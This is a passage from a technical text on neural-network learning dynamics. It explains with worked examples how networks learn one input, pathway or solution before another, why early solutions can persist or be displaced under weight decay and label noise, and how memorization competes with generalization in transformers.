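where d is the variance of the input and s its correlation with the target, here 2 for sound and 1.5 for images. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 1, sound reaches half its final amplitude at 3.3 and images at 4.7. But learning a branch lowers the loss by s²/(2d), which is 0.5 for sound and 1.125 for images. The network first learns the input that helps less, because speed depends on s and the benefit also depends on d.

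*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) calls this effect "superficial modality preference". Starting near zero, its model first reaches a stationary point where it uses only one kind of sensor, and only later reaches the full solution.

Correlation between the inputs lengthens the wait. If sound and image have covariance 1 and the target stays the same, s becomes 3.5 for sound and 2 for image. The sound branch first rises to 3.5/4 = 0.875, above its correct coefficient of 0.5, because it also predicts part of what the image contributes. This lowers the image's remaining correlation with the target from 2 to 1.125. To leading order, the image branch switches on at time 4.6, rather than at 3.5 as it would alone. The sound coefficient then falls back to 0.5, so here the network does lose part of what it learned, because the inputs overlap.

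The delay between learning the first branch and the second depends on where the branches meet. If they meet after the first weight matrix and the network has one output, a single hidden unit can represent both inputs, and there is no intermediate saddle. If each branch has two separate matrices, two small weights in the second branch still have to grow after the first branch has been learned, and the delay is proportional to ln(1/ε), where ε is the size of the starting weights. If each branch has three, the delay is proportional to 1/ε.

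The early solution can also become permanent. With fewer training examples than sound features, the sound branch alone can fit all the targets, including the part that depends on the images. If it does so before the image branch has grown, the error vanishes and the image branch stays near zero. The network has then reached a global minimum of the training loss that does not use the images.

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues that the first transient determines the outcome of training in deep nonlinear networks, so analysing where training would eventually end is irrelevant. This claim goes further than the linear model, in which the outcome depends on whether any training error is left for the second input to correct. The paper's experiments found lasting effects of early training even with stereo and multiview images, where no source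 is more informative than another.

### Early alignment that traps a ReLU network

The best solution for a network too narrow for the task is usually only a saddle for a wider network, so training the wider network eventually moves away from it. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that a ReLU network can nevertheless converge to such a solution, even with infinitely many hidden units.

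Their data consist of three points in a V shape. For example, inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1 meet their conditions. Two ReLU units can fit these points exactly, with one responding to the middle and right-hand points and the other to the middle and left-hand points. Each unit has a bias, which is a weight on a constant input of 1.

While the weights are small, each unit with a positive outgoing weight turns towards a direction that correlates well with the targets of the points it responds to. This data set has only one such direction, which lies almost entirely along the bias, and a unit pointing in it responds to all three inputs. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the units line up while the network's output is still close to zero, within a time proportional to ln(1/α), where α is the size of the starting weights.

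The aligned units then grow together. They are active on every training point, so ReLU has no effect on them and they behave as one linear unit. This unit converges to the ordinary least-squares line. In the example, this line is the constant 0.7, with errors of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3 and a loss of 0.09.

A new unit that responded only to the right-hand point could lower the loss, but none is available. All units with positive outgoing weights have aligned with the common direction, except any that respond to no training point and so have zero gradient. Units with negative outgoing weights can't lower the loss either, because the errors are positive at the two ends and negative in the middle, and subtracting any ReLU function of the input leaves the loss unchanged or raises it. Under the theorem's assumptions, gradient flow cannot change the sign of an outgoing weight, so no more units become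 available.

The threshold for α depends on the data but not on the width, so adding units does not help. This is consistent with earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum, which assume either smooth units or infinitely many examples. Here, the alignment that biases a small-weight network toward simple solutions also removes the directions required for a slightly more complex one.

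### Races between pathways

Gated linear networks contain switches that turn pathways on or off for each example. The network is linear once the switches are set, but it can compute nonlinear functions overall because different examples can use different pathways. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes learning in these networks as a race.

A small calculation shows why sharing gives a pathway an advantage. Suppose there are M equally common kinds of example, and all need the same mode of strength s. One pathway with amplitude u is active for every kind. Each kind also has a pathway of its own with amplitude v, active only for that kind. For balanced weights,

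τ du/dt = 2u(s − u − v) and τ dv/dt = (2/M)v(s − u − v).

Both depend on the same remaining error, but the shared pathway receives a gradient from every example and each separate one from only a fraction 1/M of them. Dividing one equation by the other gives

v/v₀ = (u/u₀)^(1/M).

With M = 4, s = 1 and both amplitudes starting at 10⁻⁶, the shared pathway ends at almost exactly 1 and the separate pathways at 0.00003. The separate pathways could solve the task equally well, but the shared pathway eliminates the error first. The amplitudes then stop changing, because nothing in this model acts on a pathway once the error is zero.

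The pathway that learns first can later shrink if its solution is only partly right. Suppose three kinds of example have targets of 1, 1 and 0 times the same input. All three share one pathway, and the first two kinds also have one each of their own. The shared pathway initially grows at a rate of 4/3 and the others at 2/3, so if all start small, the shared one learns first and settles near 2/3, the average target. This leaves an error of 1/3 on the first two kinds, and their own pathways now grow at a rate of 2/9. As these pathways take over fitting the first two kinds, the shared pathway mostly adds error on the third, so it shrinks.

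The shared pathway shrinks slowly. Near the end, u decreases at a rate of (2/3)u², so it falls roughly as 1.5/t instead of exponentially. At the final solution, the shared pathway contributes nothing. Overlap causes this displacement without regularization or noise, much as correlated inputs can drive a coefficient to zero in a diagonal network.

### Slow changes after the data are fitted

Weight decay can't displace a balanced mode, but it can slowly change a solution that depends on how training began. In a two-weight mode, it shrinks the imbalance a² − b² as e^(−2λt/τ). With τ = 1, λ = 0.001 and an initial imbalance of 10, the network fits the target in less than one time unit, but the imbalance takes about 1,150 units to fall to 1. With a single mode, the output hardly changes during this time as the weights move along a curve of nearly equally good solutions.

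When many functions fit the data, the same drift can change the function. Take a diagonal network with coefficients β₁ and β₂, trained on one example with inputs (1, 0.5) and target 1. With weight decay, the formula for a coefficient becomes

β_i = (αe^(−λt))² sinh(2G_i),

where α is the starting scale and G_i the accumulated gradient. In this formula, weight decay acts like a starting scale that keeps shrinking. The table uses α = 10 and λ = 0.001.

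| Time | Effective starting scale | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2,300 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 4,600 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 6,900 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The network first reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as a single layer would. It stays near this lazy solution until the effective scale has fallen to about 1, at t = ln(α)/λ, and then moves to the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Regularization causes this move, but only because the data allow more than one fit. The second coefficient falls from 0.4 to nearly zero. Whether the second solution predicts new data better depends on whether the true rule is sparse.

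Lyu and colleagues proved in 2023 that this kind of delay occurs in a broad class of networks, not only diagonal ones, when the starting weights are large and weight decay is small. Training stays near the lazy solution until a time of about ln(α)/λ and then leaves it sharply. They offered this as an explanation of grokking, as Nishiyama and Imaizumi later did for their model. In 2025, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir described the limit of vanishing weight decay more generally. Gradient flow first settles on the set of solutions as if there were no weight decay. Then, over times of order 1/λ, it moves along that set in the direction that reduces the sum of squared weights fastest.

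Random errors in the labels can cause a similar drift without any penalty. In discrete training, a step of size η multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error on the example. With exact labels, r becomes zero once the network fits them, and the imbalance stops changing. Adding a fresh random error of size σ to the label at each step keeps r from settling at zero, so the imbalance shrinks on a timescale of 1/(η²σ²) steps. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1 this is 10,000 steps, whereas a mode with an imbalance of 10 approaches its target in a few tens of steps.

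Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, proved a related result for a linear network with many hidden units, one output and a standard lazy start. Noisy labels make the outgoing weights oscillate, and the oscillation gradually shrinks the incoming weights. For m hidden units, the network leaves the lazy regime after a number of steps proportional to

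√(ln m)/(σ²η²√m).

Halving the learning rate therefore makes this phase four times as long. Once all the weights are small, the hidden units align with the target as they do when training starts from small weights. The network then converges in about ln(1/η)/(ηL²) further steps, where L is the length of the target weights.

The theorem does not show that the network fits the data before leaving the lazy regime, so it does not by itself describe one complete solution replacing another. The analysis of the second phase also uses plain gradient descent without label noise. In an experiment on 64 CIFAR-10 images, a wide image network trained with exact labels behaved almost like its lazy approximation. With noisy labels, it followed a clearly different path and its first-layer weights shrank.

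### Memorizing and generalizing at different rates

The same reasoning applies when a network can either memorize the training set or learn a method that also works on new examples. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer that sees N labelled items and must give the label of one of them. It can copy the label from the context or remember the labels of all K items in the training set. Their simplified model adds the output of an attention head, which copies, to that of a fully connected network, which memorizes. The two affect each other only through the remaining error. The time needed to learn copying is proportional to N, and the time needed to memorize is proportional to about K^0.7, so the transformer learns to copy only if K is large enough for memorizing to be slower. The predicted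 threshold for K grows as N^1.43, and experiments gave an exponent of 1.41. At N = 100 the threshold was about 10,000 items, and near it some random starts led to copying and others to memorizing, with few results in between. Once the transformer has learned to copy, it continues to memorize very slowly because little error is left. Without weight decay on the attention head, the ability to copy lasts. With enough weight decay, the head shrinks once memorized labels have made it unnecessary, and the transformer loses the ability to use new labels.

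Memorizing was slow in that model, but the fully connected network had enough capacity to finish. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) separates the effects of speed and capacity by finding two thresholds in the diversity of the training data. Above the first, memorizing takes longer than forming the generalizing circuit, which takes about the same time regardless of diversity. The second reflects a limit on how much the model can memorize. Between the two, a network can generalize first and memorize later. The paper draws a parallel with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Recent work finds that these models also generalize early in training and memorize later, at a time that depends on the size of the data set.

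Montanari and Urbani found a similar pattern in 2025 for wide networks with one hidden layer, using dynamical mean-field theory. The network learns the features of the target first and fits the noise in a fixed training set on a much longer timescale, which grows with the width. In that late phase the error on new data rises, and the network can partly unlearn the features it had found. The network leaves its first solution because the noise stays the same throughout training and can be memorized. In the linear model of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, fresh label noise at every step instead pushes the network towards learning features.
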